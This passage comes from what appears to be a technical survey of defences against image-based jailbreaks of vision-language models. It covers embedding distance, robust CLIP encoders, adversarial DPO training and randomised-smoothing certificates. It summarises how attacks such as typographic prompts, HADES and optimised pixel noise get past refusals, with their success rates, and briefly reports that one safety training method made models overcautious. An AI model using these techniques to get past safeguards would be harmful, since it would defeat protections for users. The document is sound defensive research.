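The experiment shows that classifiers trained against small pixel changes can fail against large style changes. It leaves open whether such changes are small in a general-purpose embedding, and CLIP distances may not show the same pattern.

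### Closeness to the text of a request

Balakrishnan and Mendapara's April 2026 study provides more recent evidence from jailbreak attempts on VLMs. Before the experiments with optimised pixels described earlier, they tested whether embedding distance predicts which pages of harmful text succeed. They rendered 1,000 prompts as images at twelve font sizes and, at one of those sizes, under ten visual changes such as blur and rotation. They then measured the distance between each image's embedding and that of the same prompt as text, using two embedding models, one of them a CLIP-style model called JinaCLIP.

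Pages closer to their text in embedding space tended to succeed more often. The correlation between distance and attack success rate ran from −0.71 to −0.93 across font sizes and from −0.63 to −0.99 across visual changes, depending on the VLM and embedding model. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The table gives some of the JinaCLIP distances with their success rates in percent.

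| Page | Distance to text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel font | 1.265 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8-pixel font | 1.242 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10-pixel font | 1.192 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20-pixel font | 1.115 | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 20-pixel font, rotated 90° | 1.173 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |
| 20-pixel font, heavy blur | 1.244 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

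The correlations are strong, but each is computed from only ten or twelve averages, and legibility may explain much of them. Success rises steeply between 6 and 10 pixels, where the writing becomes readable. Between 10 and 20 pixels, the distance falls more than it does between 8 and 10, but success barely changes on GPT-4o and Mistral and drops on Claude.

Distance also predicts attack success poorly when the kind of change differs. The 8-pixel page and the blurred page are almost equally far from their text, but with Mistral the 8-pixel page succeeded on 67.9% of prompts and the blurred page on 26.7%. The rotated page is closer to its text than the 10-pixel page is, but it succeeded less often on all four models.

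Their later experiment with optimised pixels shows that moving a page's embedding towards a harmful text doesn't reliably make the attack stronger. For Mistral and Qwen, whose starting rates were not zero by design, the attack's success rate rose in five of ten comparisons and fell in the other five. On one set of degraded pages, the rate for Mistral dropped from 86% to 74%.

Most importantly, the study measured distance to a text, while an image-side bound limits distance from a clean image. All the distances in the table are above 1.1, so even the most legible page has a cosine similarity below 0.4 with the text. These distances don't show how far any page is from a harmless photograph or a page with a recipe. The study supports using embeddings to help predict which typographic attacks will work, but it gives no value for r.

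### What a CLIP embedding keeps

The usefulness of an embedding bound depends on what images with similar embeddings have in common. One way to examine this is with unCLIP, an image generator built by Ramesh and colleagues, whose decoder draws a picture to match a given CLIP embedding. The decoder can draw many pictures from the same embedding, so the features they share are probably in the embedding, and the features that vary probably aren't.

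Redrawings of a surrealist painting kept the clock and the style but changed smaller details, and redrawings of a logo kept its overlapping strokes and colour gradients. When Ramesh and colleagues reduced embeddings to their few most important directions, the decoder drew the right general type of scene, such as food with perhaps a container. Adding more directions brought back the specific objects, such as tomatoes and a bottle. A moderate r could therefore allow changes in an object's exact form while excluding a different type of scene.

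The embedding captured less reliably which property belongs to which object. In redrawings of scenes with several objects, the decoder swapped the colours of two objects or got their relative sizes wrong. It also struggled to write coherent text, and Ramesh and colleagues suggest that CLIP may not encode spelling precisely. If so, a recipe and a harmful request in the same font could have fairly similar embeddings, and a bound loose enough to allow ordinary changes to a page might also allow replacing one with the other.

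Their best-known example is a photograph of an apple with a note reading "iPod" attached. Among the candidate labels, CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith", the apple's variety. Yet the decoder still generated apples from the same embedding, and never an iPod, so the embedding still encoded the apple even though its closest label was "iPod". A defender who checked only the label would conclude that the content had changed completely, although the decoder's images would suggest that it had hardly changed.

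Redrawings are only indirect evidence because the decoder has its own weaknesses. It first generates an image at 64 × 64 pixels, which is too small to show much text, and the captions in its training data may not have helped it learn to spell. A VLM that takes patch vectors as input can also recover words that the single CLIP vector represents poorly.

A model can evidently respond very differently to an image whose CLIP embedding is close to the original's, so a defender still has to test the images inside an embedding bound. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026) altered images and prompts together to make VLMs write much longer answers, which uses more of the operator's computing time. The altered images generally kept a high cosine similarity to the originals in CLIP's embedding space. Long answers aren't jailbreaks,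 and some of the effect may have come from the prompts.

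## Which training protects better, against pixel changes or embedding changes?

A defender who has chosen a perturbation set can train a model on it as well as test the model with it. Adversarial training takes the same form for a VLM as for Laidlaw and colleagues' classifiers. If S(x) is the perturbation set around image x, t is the text prompt and y is the answer the model should give, the goal is to find weights θ that solve

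$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(F_\theta(x', t),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum, usually with a few steps of PGD, and then adjusts θ slightly to lower the loss on the resulting image. The search has to be repeated at every training step because the worst image changes as the weights change. With ten steps of PGD, this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training.

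For a jailbreak, y is a refusal. The search can either change the image's pixels within a ball S(x) or change the vectors inside the model.

### A pixel attack with an embedding loss

In 2024, *Robust CLIP* applied this idea to the vision encoder alone. Its method, FARE, copies CLIP's image encoder and trains the copy φ to give nearly the same output as the original encoder φ_org, even when an attacker changes the pixels:

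$$\min_{\varphi}\; \sum_{x}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

FARE trains against pixel changes, even though its loss is a distance in embedding space. Its attacks come from a pixel ball around the clean image, and it tries to keep the embeddings of all images in that ball close to the clean image's original embedding. It never trains on a different photograph with a similar embedding.

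FARE's embedding loss needs no labels or captions, and a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. Keeping the embeddings close to their original values also preserves CLIP's comparisons between images and text. If an embedding has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, its cosine similarity with any caption's embedding changes by at most 0.1. The training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

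FARE worked very well against small, targeted changes. At 4/255, LLaVA-1.5 wrote the attacker's chosen sentence in all 150 attempts with the original encoder, but in none with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255. A shopper would need this kind of protection if a seller hid noise in a product photo.

The jailbreak results were weaker. *Robust CLIP* ran Qi and colleagues' attack separately against each encoder and tried 40 harmful prompts. With pixel changes of up to 16/255, 24 prompts succeeded with the original encoder and 15 with FARE. At 64/255, the counts were 36 and 23. Even with an unaltered photo, 12 prompts succeeded with the original encoder and 13 with FARE. FARE couldn't have reduced that number much, because its loss trains the encoder to keep its original embeddings of clean images.

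### Jailbreaks that mix text, pictures and noise

*Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) tested whether this kind of protection extends beyond noise. Its encoder, Sim-CLIP+, is also trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255, but the training maximises the cosine similarity between φ(x + δ) and φ(x). Both embeddings come from the encoder being trained, whereas FARE's loss includes the original CLIP. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would score perfectly. To prevent this, the training holds each embedding fixed in turn while adjusting the other.

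The tests used two versions of LLaVA with different language models. One attack, ImgJP, uses the same image for every request, with optimised noise of up to 16/255. Another, HADES, renders harmful words as text, combines them with a picture from an image generator, and adds optimised noise. The table gives attack success rates in percent. JailGuard is a separate defence that makes altered copies of an input and checks whether the model's replies to them differ. It was tested here with the original CLIP encoder.

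| Attack | Language model | Original CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP+ | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | Llama-2-13B | 28.0 | 18.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 |
| ImgJP | Vicuna-7B | 34.0 | 24.0 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| HADES, violence | Llama-2-13B | 84.0 | 74.5 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| HADES, violence | Vicuna-7B | 96.0 | 77.0 | 72.3 | 71.3 |
| HADES, toxic content | Llama-2-13B | 82.0 | 76.3 | 73.3 | 61.0 |
| HADES, toxic content | Vicuna-7B | 92.0 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 73.1 |

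Sim-CLIP+ prevented nearly half of ImgJP's successes but at most a quarter of HADES's. With the new encoder, HADES still succeeded on 64% to 74% of requests. This would be expected if the encoder neutralises some of the noise but leaves the written words and the generated picture in place.

The drop for HADES may also occur because robust encoders tend to be worse at reading text, and a VLM that can't read a harmful request can't comply with it. The experiment didn't test HADES's three ingredients separately, so its results don't show whether the drop comes from better resistance to noise or worse reading.

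Hossain and Imteaj also ran Qi and colleagues' attack with 100 prompts at budgets of 16/255 and 128/255. On the Llama version at 16/255, the share of replies with at least one of six kinds of toxicity was 43% with the original encoder, 34% with Sim-CLIP+ and 48% with FARE, so FARE did worse than no defence. At 128/255, the shares were 62%, 34% and 36%. These figures need caution because, for the original encoder at 16/255, the table lists 48% of replies as toxic but only 43% as having any of the six problems, although toxicity is one of the six.

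The robust encoders also had an advantage because the attack images weren't optimised against them. Hossain and Imteaj made the ImgJP and HADES images on MiniGPT-4, and for Qi and colleagues' attack they made one image per budget on a LLaVA model and reused it. Image jailbreaks transferred poorly between models in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, so any change of encoder might have weakened these attacks.

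### Moving away from CLIP's embeddings

Malik, Naseer and Khan made a much broader comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026). They argue that requiring a robust encoder to imitate CLIP limits how robust the encoder can become.

A page with very faint writing shows how that could happen. Suppose the writing differs from the white background by 8/255, and the original CLIP gives the page and a blank page quite different embeddings. An image with writing half as dark is within 4/255 of both pages, so FARE's loss at ε = 4/255 pushes its embedding toward the original embeddings of both. If those two embeddings are a distance D apart, the image's embedding must be at least D/2 from one of them. An encoder trained without fixed target embeddings could avoid the conflict by giving all three images the same embedding, but it could then no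 longer distinguish the page with writing from the blank one.

Malik and colleagues put several encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B:

- the original CLIP;
- FARE and Sim-CLIP, which fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet;
- ViT-B/16, an image classifier with adversarial training only on ImageNet;
- AdvXLCLIP-L, which had CLIP-style adversarial training on image–caption pairs from the web;
- AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, which had the same kind of web training followed by adversarial training on ImageNet.

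Training a whole VLM around each candidate is expensive, so they first used a cheaper test. They froze a robust encoder φ_r and trained a matrix W to convert its output into CLIP's embedding space by minimising

$$1 - \cos\big(\varphi_{\text{CLIP}}(x),\, W\varphi_r(x)\big)$$

Images were then classified by comparing their converted embeddings with CLIP's text embeddings, while a PGD attack changed the pixels by up to 1/255. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well, but encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse.

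Here a robust encoder only has to contain the information in CLIP's embeddings in a form that a matrix can extract. This is a looser requirement than FARE's, under which the two embeddings must be nearly equal. The test's ranking held up in the full VLM, but that comparison included only three of the robust encoders tested this way, which is a small sample for judging the test's predictions.

The next table gives average scores at 8/255. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. Scores for answers to questions about images are percentage accuracy. The basic attack targets one reference caption or answer. The strong attack targets several, then attacks the images on which it failed again, using higher numerical precision.

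| Encoder | Captions: no attack | Captions: basic | Captions: strong | Answers: no attack | Answers: basic | Answers: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
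| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L did better than FARE both with and without an attack. With the same pixel budget, the strong attack cut FARE's caption score to a third of what it was under the basic attack, so an evaluation's result can depend heavily on the attack's search method.

These results don't prove that staying close to CLIP's embeddings limits FARE's robustness. AdvXLCLIP-L also differs from FARE in its adversarial training, which used far more images and included captions. ViT-B/16 was not trained to match CLIP's embeddings, yet it was less robust than FARE under the strong attack. Malik and colleagues call FARE and Sim-CLIP plug-and-play baselines but describe the whole comparison as standard LLaVA training, so it is unclear whether retraining the VLM contributed to the difference. An encoder trained on the web data with FARE's loss would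 be a fairer comparison.

They then applied adversarial training to the VLM itself, with changes of up to 4/255. They froze the encoder and trained the projector and language model. With AdvXLCLIP-L, this raised the scores under the strong attack from 41.6 to 43.5 for captions and from 25.9 to 30.2 for answers. The scores without an attack fell to 92.1 for captions and 49.4 for answers. When they trained the encoder as well, the caption score under attack fell to 35.1.

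With the original CLIP, the same training lowered the caption score without an attack from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strong attack still reduced performance to almost nothing. This is probably because the frozen encoder had already lost the information the language model needed.

### Jailbreaks at larger budgets

None of this training used jailbreaks, but Malik and colleagues also ran Qi and colleagues' attack with white-box access to each model. The table shows how many of about 1,200 prompts led to replies that an automatic classifier judged toxic.

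| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the VLM also trained | 196 | 252 | 261 |

All the robust encoders helped at 16/255, which is four times the 4/255 training budget of FARE and Sim-CLIP. At 128/255, FARE did worse than the original CLIP, although it had done better than CLIP in Hossain and Imteaj's earlier test at 128/255. The two tests used different prompts and judges. They also used different attacks, because the earlier test reused an image made on another model.

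Even at 128/255, AdvXLCLIP-L's count stayed at about half the original CLIP's. That is encouraging for a defence that wasn't trained on jailbreaks, but it's still more than one prompt in five. As in Qi and colleagues' tests, a larger budget didn't always give a stronger attack. The original CLIP's count fell when the budget rose from 16/255 to 64/255, so the counts probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve, perhaps for the robust encoders too.

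### Large changes that keep the content

Robust encoders should cope well with fog or low contrast if their robustness to small pixel changes extends to larger edits. Malik and colleagues tested 15 common kinds of image damage at five severity levels. The next table shows the percentage drop in caption score from the mildest level to the most severe.

| Damage | Original CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXL-G | AdvXLCLIP-L |
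|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 27.9 | 31.2 |
| Brightness | 3.9 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Lower contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 94.9 |

The robust encoders handled JPEG compression better than the original CLIP, but performed much worse under fog and low contrast. Malik and colleagues emphasise that the AdvXL encoders usually beat FARE and Sim-CLIP. The comparison with the original CLIP matters more for someone worried about semantic edits, and the original CLIP beat all the robust encoders on the last three rows.

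The faint writing suggests why. An encoder that ignores every change of up to 4/255 must also ignore an object that differs from its background by no more than that. Fog and low contrast shrink that difference, so more of the picture falls within the range the encoder was trained to ignore. The pattern was the same but weaker for answering questions than for writing captions. On one standard set of questions, fog lowered accuracy by 7.8% with the original CLIP and 17.8% with AdvXLCLIP-L.

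These results show that a VLM can become more robust inside a pixel ball while becoming less robust to ordinary changes outside it. However, they involve accidental changes that worsen captions, so they don't show that the model is easier to jailbreak.

Robust encoders lose other abilities too. On questions about writing in images, accuracy without an attack was 42.9% with the original CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP. Hossain and Imteaj had reported almost no loss in performance, but they tested only general captions and questions that require outside knowledge, which would not reveal the loss in reading. FARE and Sim-CLIP also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture.

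### Training against changes inside the model

Latent adversarial training skips the image and changes the vectors inside the model. Split the model into an early part h, which computes internal vectors from the image and text, and a later part g, which turns them into an answer. Training then looks for a change u to the vectors that makes the later part fail:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|u\| \le r} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x,t) + u),\, y\big) \Big]$$

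This set is defined in embedding space, so it may include vectors that no image produces. Training on those vectors could in principle help, since the model might learn to refuse whatever the attack looks like. Some of that training could also be wasted on inputs that cannot occur.

*Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) directly compared image-side and latent training. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, here a safe answer $Y_p$ and a harmful one $Y_r$. DPO raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the harmful one, measured against a fixed reference model.

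Their method, ADPO, adds adversarial training in two places. It first trains the reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ to give safe answers under attack. It then finds the change δ* that makes the harmful answer most likely, and trains the final model $f_\theta$ with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{f_\theta(Y_p \mid x+\delta^*, t)}{f_{\text{ref}}(Y_p \mid x, t)} - \beta \log \frac{f_\theta(Y_r \mid x+\delta^*, t)}{f_{\text{ref}}(Y_r \mid x, t)}\right)$$

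Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to differences from the reference model. The image version changes pixels within an l_p ball, while the latent version changes activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of the language model. Those activations already combine image and text information, so the latent version does not test training within a ball of CLIP embeddings.

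The next table gives attack success rates in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The pixel attack optimises a separate image for each request. "Written" attacks put jailbreak prompts into pictures. "Composed" attacks use collections of harmful images made with text or image generators. "Text" attacks pair a written jailbreak prompt with an image. MM-Vet measures general ability, so higher scores are better.

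| Training | Pixel attack | Written | Composed | Text | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 22.2 | 55.1 | 42.0 | 29.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers | 76.0 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 33.0 | 0.7 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 28.9 |
| Robust reference only, image | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Robust reference only, latent | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 23.4 |
| Attack in DPO loss only, image | 8.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 28.9 |
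| Attack in DPO loss only, latent | 31.5 | 1.0 | 23.1 | 14.9 | 28.9 |
| Full ADPO, image | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 |
| Full ADPO, latent | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 25.1 |

Image-space training did slightly better overall. The two methods were nearly equal in their full versions and in the versions with only a robust reference model. When the attack appeared only in the DPO loss, the latent version was much worse, and did worse than ordinary DPO on composed images and text attacks. Weng and colleagues call this a slightly negative result, though a rise from 8.8% to 23.1% on composed images seems more than slight. They suggest that training overfitted to particular patterns in the internal vectors.

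The table gives no reason to think latent training is better at stopping semantic edits, but it also doesn't show that pixel training stops them by itself. The 200 harmful training examples included 80 that used rendered text or generated images, so the model had already seen both kinds of attack. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the success of written attacks from 22.2% to 0.5%, which left adversarial training almost nothing to improve. On composed images, ordinary DPO accounted for 46 of the 55 percentage points that full image-space ADPO removed.

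Adversarial training helped most against optimised pixels. Ordinary fine-tuning barely affected that attack's success rate and DPO left it at 33%, but full ADPO reduced it to 0.5% in image space. For written or composed requests, the choice of training examples seems to matter far more than whether training uses pixel or embedding changes.

The protection substantially lowered the models' scores on several tests of general ability. Full image-space ADPO reduced LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score by 19%, compared with 3% for ordinary DPO. Its score on LLaVABench, a set of open-ended questions about images, fell from 59.5 to 48.2. The newer LLaVA-1.6 fell from 66.8 to 50.9 on LLaVABench and from 500 to 433 points out of 1,000 on a reading test. Scores on a multiple-choice test hardly changed, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the decline. Weng and colleagues suggest that the training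 made the models overcautious with harmless requests. The latent version of ADPO scored 0.9 points higher on MM-Vet than the image version, a difference too small to settle which version reduces general ability less.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a model was trained can look for weaknesses the training didn't address. *Robust CLIP* and Malik and colleagues gave their attackers the defended model's weights, which is a more informative test than reusing images. But both relied on an existing jailbreak attack, and *Robust CLIP* warns that its jailbreak test may overestimate robustness. Weng and colleagues also used white-box attacks, but they didn't design a new one to target ADPO. Because they trained with PGD, a near-zero success rate for another gradient attack on pixels is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

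Malik and colleagues tested a defence that needs no training, which adds random noise to each image before the VLM reads it. With the original CLIP, this raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The noise still helped against a more informed attacker who optimised images over many noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit doesn't extend to an attacker who can fully adapt to the defence.

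An informed attacker using semantic edits would probably start with a disguise missing from the training data, such as a picture cipher or a replaced object, and then add noise optimised against the defended model. HADES comes closest to this combination, but Hossain and Imteaj prepared its images on a different model. All four studies also used small open VLMs no newer than LLaVA-1.6 (January 2024). Their success rates are therefore weak evidence about current models, which have had much more safety training on images.

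## What can be certified in embedding space?

A certificate covers a whole perturbation set, including attacks that nobody has tried. But *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most proof methods only work on networks much smaller than those in use. Randomised smoothing is the main exception, because it treats the model as a black box and only requires running it many times.

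### Randomised smoothing

Suppose a classifier labels images A or B, and a tiny pixel change can flip its answer. Randomised smoothing replaces that answer with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, records the classifier's label, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. If two images are close together, the distributions of their noisy copies overlap heavily, so their vote shares can't differ much, whatever the classifier does.

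If a share p_A of the noisy copies gets label A, and p_A is above one half, then the vote returns A for every image within an l_2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, not the encoder φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99 give a radius of 1.16. More noise increases R for a given p_A, but it also hides more of the image, which tends to lower p_A.

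We have to estimate p_A from a sample, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound on p_A and has a small chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. If all 100 noisy copies get label A, we can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above 0.933, which gives R = 0.75 at σ = 0.5. With 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius at the same σ and confidence is about 1.6.

These radii are small compared with the budgets in attack papers. On a 224 × 224 image, an l_2 ball of radius 1.6 contains the whole l_∞ ball of radius ε only for ε up to about 1/255.

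### How far an attack can move the embedding

*Feature-Space Smoothing* applies the same idea to an encoder φ whose output has length 1. The smoothed encoder averages the embeddings of noisy copies:

$$\hat{\varphi}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[\varphi(x + \eta)\big]$$

The Gaussian robustness score measures how well the embedding survives that noise:

$$S(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\cos\big(\varphi(x+\eta),\, \varphi(x)\big)\big]\Big)$$

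A score of 1 means that noise never changes the embedding, and 0.5 means that the noisy embeddings have an average cosine of 0 with the clean one. The theorem says that for every image x′ with $\|x' - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon$,

$$\cos\big(\hat{\varphi}(x'),\, \varphi(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

The proof uses the clean embedding φ(x) as a fixed target and defines the score S(x′) as how well noisy copies of x′ match that target on average. Because S averages over Gaussian noise, Φ⁻¹(S) can drop by at most ε/σ over a distance of ε, so S(x′) is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ε/σ).

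Doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives the inner product of φ̂(x′) and φ(x). To get the cosine, we divide by the length of φ̂(x′). That length is at most 1 because φ̂(x′) is an average of vectors of length 1, so when the inner product is positive, the cosine is at least as large.

The theorem assumes an l_2 limit on the pixel change, Gaussian noise with the same σ on every pixel value, embeddings of length 1, and a score S(x) strictly between 0 and 1. Φ⁻¹(S(x)) must also exceed ε/σ to keep the bound above zero. The theorem assumes nothing about the encoder's architecture. The formula uses the exact score, so a strict certificate also needs a lower confidence bound on S(x).

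As an example, take an average cosine of 0.8 between noisy and clean embeddings, so S = 0.9, with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.282, the bound is

$$2\,\Phi(1.282 - 0.5) - 1 = 2 \times 0.783 - 1 \approx 0.57$$

No attack of that size can push the cosine below 0.57, which corresponds to an embedding distance of 0.93. Guaranteeing a cosine of 0.9 at the same ε and σ would require an average cosine of about 0.97 under noise.

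An l_2 budget of 0.25 is tiny. An attacker could use it up by changing about 4,000 of the image's 150,528 values by one step of 1/255 each.

### Raising the bound

Ordinary encoders perform poorly under heavy noise, so their scores are low. *Feature-Space Smoothing* adds a module called the Gaussian Smoothness Booster, which leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans each noisy copy before it reaches the encoder, and a second small network, the mapper, corrects the embedding afterwards. Both networks are trained to bring the noisy embedding closer to the clean one. The mapper is also trained to preserve the features' usual mean and spread and to change nothing when there is no noise.

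The theorem still applies if the output again has length 1, because the denoiser, encoder and mapper together form one larger encoder.

The table gives the percentage of images whose cosine is guaranteed to exceed 0.5, using σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are also encoders trained on images and text.

| Encoder | Added module | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | Average radius |
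|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.101 |
| CLIP | Yes | 94.3 | 37.2 | 0.8 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | No | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.134 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 98.1 | 56.4 | 2.3 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | No | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.009 |
| EVA-CLIP | Yes | 74.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 0.363 |

The module makes a large difference, but the test images came from the same 50 ImageNet classes as its training images, so its bounds might be much weaker for screenshots or pages of text. A cosine of 0.5 is also a loose standard, since it allows an angle of 60° and even unrelated pictures tend to have a positive cosine in CLIP. These results also apply to the single vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA uses the patch vectors.

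Attacks suggest that many images are more robust than their certificates show. The stronger of two attacks left all of the CLIP embeddings above a cosine of 0.5 at ε = 0.5, 98% at ε = 2, and only 5.4% at ε = 8. The weaker attack left 79.8% above 0.5 at ε = 8.

### From a stable embedding to a safe answer

A bound on the embedding is enough when a simple rule turns the embedding into a decision. In caption retrieval, CLIP picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine with the image's. Let a_y be the image's cosine with the best caption, a_k its cosine with a rival, and ρ the cosine between the two captions. The rival can't overtake as long as the attacked embedding's cosine with the clean one stays above

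$$\gamma = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(a_y - a_k)^2}{2(1 - \rho)}}$$

If a_y = 0.30, a_k = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, then γ is 0.997, so certifying a prediction with a close rival requires an almost perfectly stable embedding.

On COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions, CLIP with the added module retrieved a correct caption for 56.1% of images but had a certificate at ε = 0.25 for only 10.8%, using σ = 0.25. The figures for SigLIP 2 were 67.7% and 20.6%. Classification into the 50 ImageNet classes was easier because the vectors for the classes are further apart. At the same ε, with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 79.0% for CLIP and 85.6% for SigLIP 2. Ordinary randomised smoothing of the classifier gave almost the same figures, 79.0% and 86.2%.

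A language model has no such simple rule. For a VLM with text prompt t, a proof of refusal would need two links:

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \cos\big(\hat{\varphi}(x'), \varphi(x)\big) \ge \gamma$$

$$\cos\big(v, \varphi(x)\big) \ge \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the language model refuses, given } v \text{ and } t$$

*Feature-Space Smoothing* proves the link from pixels to embeddings, but not the link from embeddings to refusal, and it lists open-ended answers among its limitations. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* certifies predictions over a set of embeddings, but for CLIP-style classification.

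The refusal link is probably the harder half to prove. It must hold for every vector in a feature-side set, so one bad vector would break the proof even if no image produces it. The set is also wide, since with γ = 0.57 it includes every vector within about 55° of the clean embedding.

The size of an embedding change also doesn't reliably predict its effect. The retrieval example shows that a very small change can alter the decision. Large changes can be harmless, as in the attacks on CLIP at ε = 16, where only 0.6% of images kept a cosine above 0.5 but the classifier still labelled 86.2% correctly. Those attacks targeted the embedding and not the label, so they don't show that the classifier is robust at ε = 16.

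### Why the theorem doesn't cover semantic edits

The theorem starts from a pixel ball and derives a bound on embeddings. It doesn't prove anything about every image whose embedding satisfies a given bound.

The brightened photograph from earlier is at l_2 distance 38.8 from the original. With σ = 0.5, the theorem subtracts about 78 from Φ⁻¹(S(x)), so the bound falls to practically −1, the lowest value a cosine can take. The theorem therefore can't show that brightening barely moves the embedding, even if that is true. Keeping ε/σ at 0.5, as in the worked example, would require noise with a standard deviation about 78 times the full range of a pixel value, which would obscure the picture entirely.

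A proof of the refusal link would cover some semantic edits, because it would apply to any edited image whose smoothed embedding lies within the bound, no matter how many pixels the edit changed. Smoothing can also cover the settings of an edit, such as a rotation angle, but again only for listed edits.

### Attacks on VLMs with a smoothed encoder

*Feature-Space Smoothing* reports attacks on two older open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo-9B, instead of an end-to-end proof. The table gives percentage accuracy under FOA, an attack meant to make the model describe or choose something else. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255.

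| Model and task | Original, no attack | Smoothed, no attack | Original, attacked | Smoothed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | 92 | 92 | 1 | 65 |
| LLaVA, classification | 92.4 | 92.4 | 3.8 | 87.2 |
| LLaVA, science questions | 54 | 54 | 22 | 43 |
| OpenFlamingo, captions | 81 | 78 | 1 | 57 |

Smoothing helped a lot and reduced accuracy only slightly. It used only eight noisy copies, and the language model ran once on their average, so captioning an image took 0.89 seconds, compared with 0.53 seconds with one copy.

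But the certificate doesn't explain these results, because a 16/255 attack on a 224 × 224 image can reach an l_2 size of 24.3, while the average certified radii are around 0.5. The attackers had full access to the encoder and the added module, but the attacks kept their original settings, so an attack designed around the noise might do better. In these tests, which didn't include jailbreaks, LLaVA's classification accuracy with smoothing fell to 35.2% at 32/255.

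### Certifying a verdict instead

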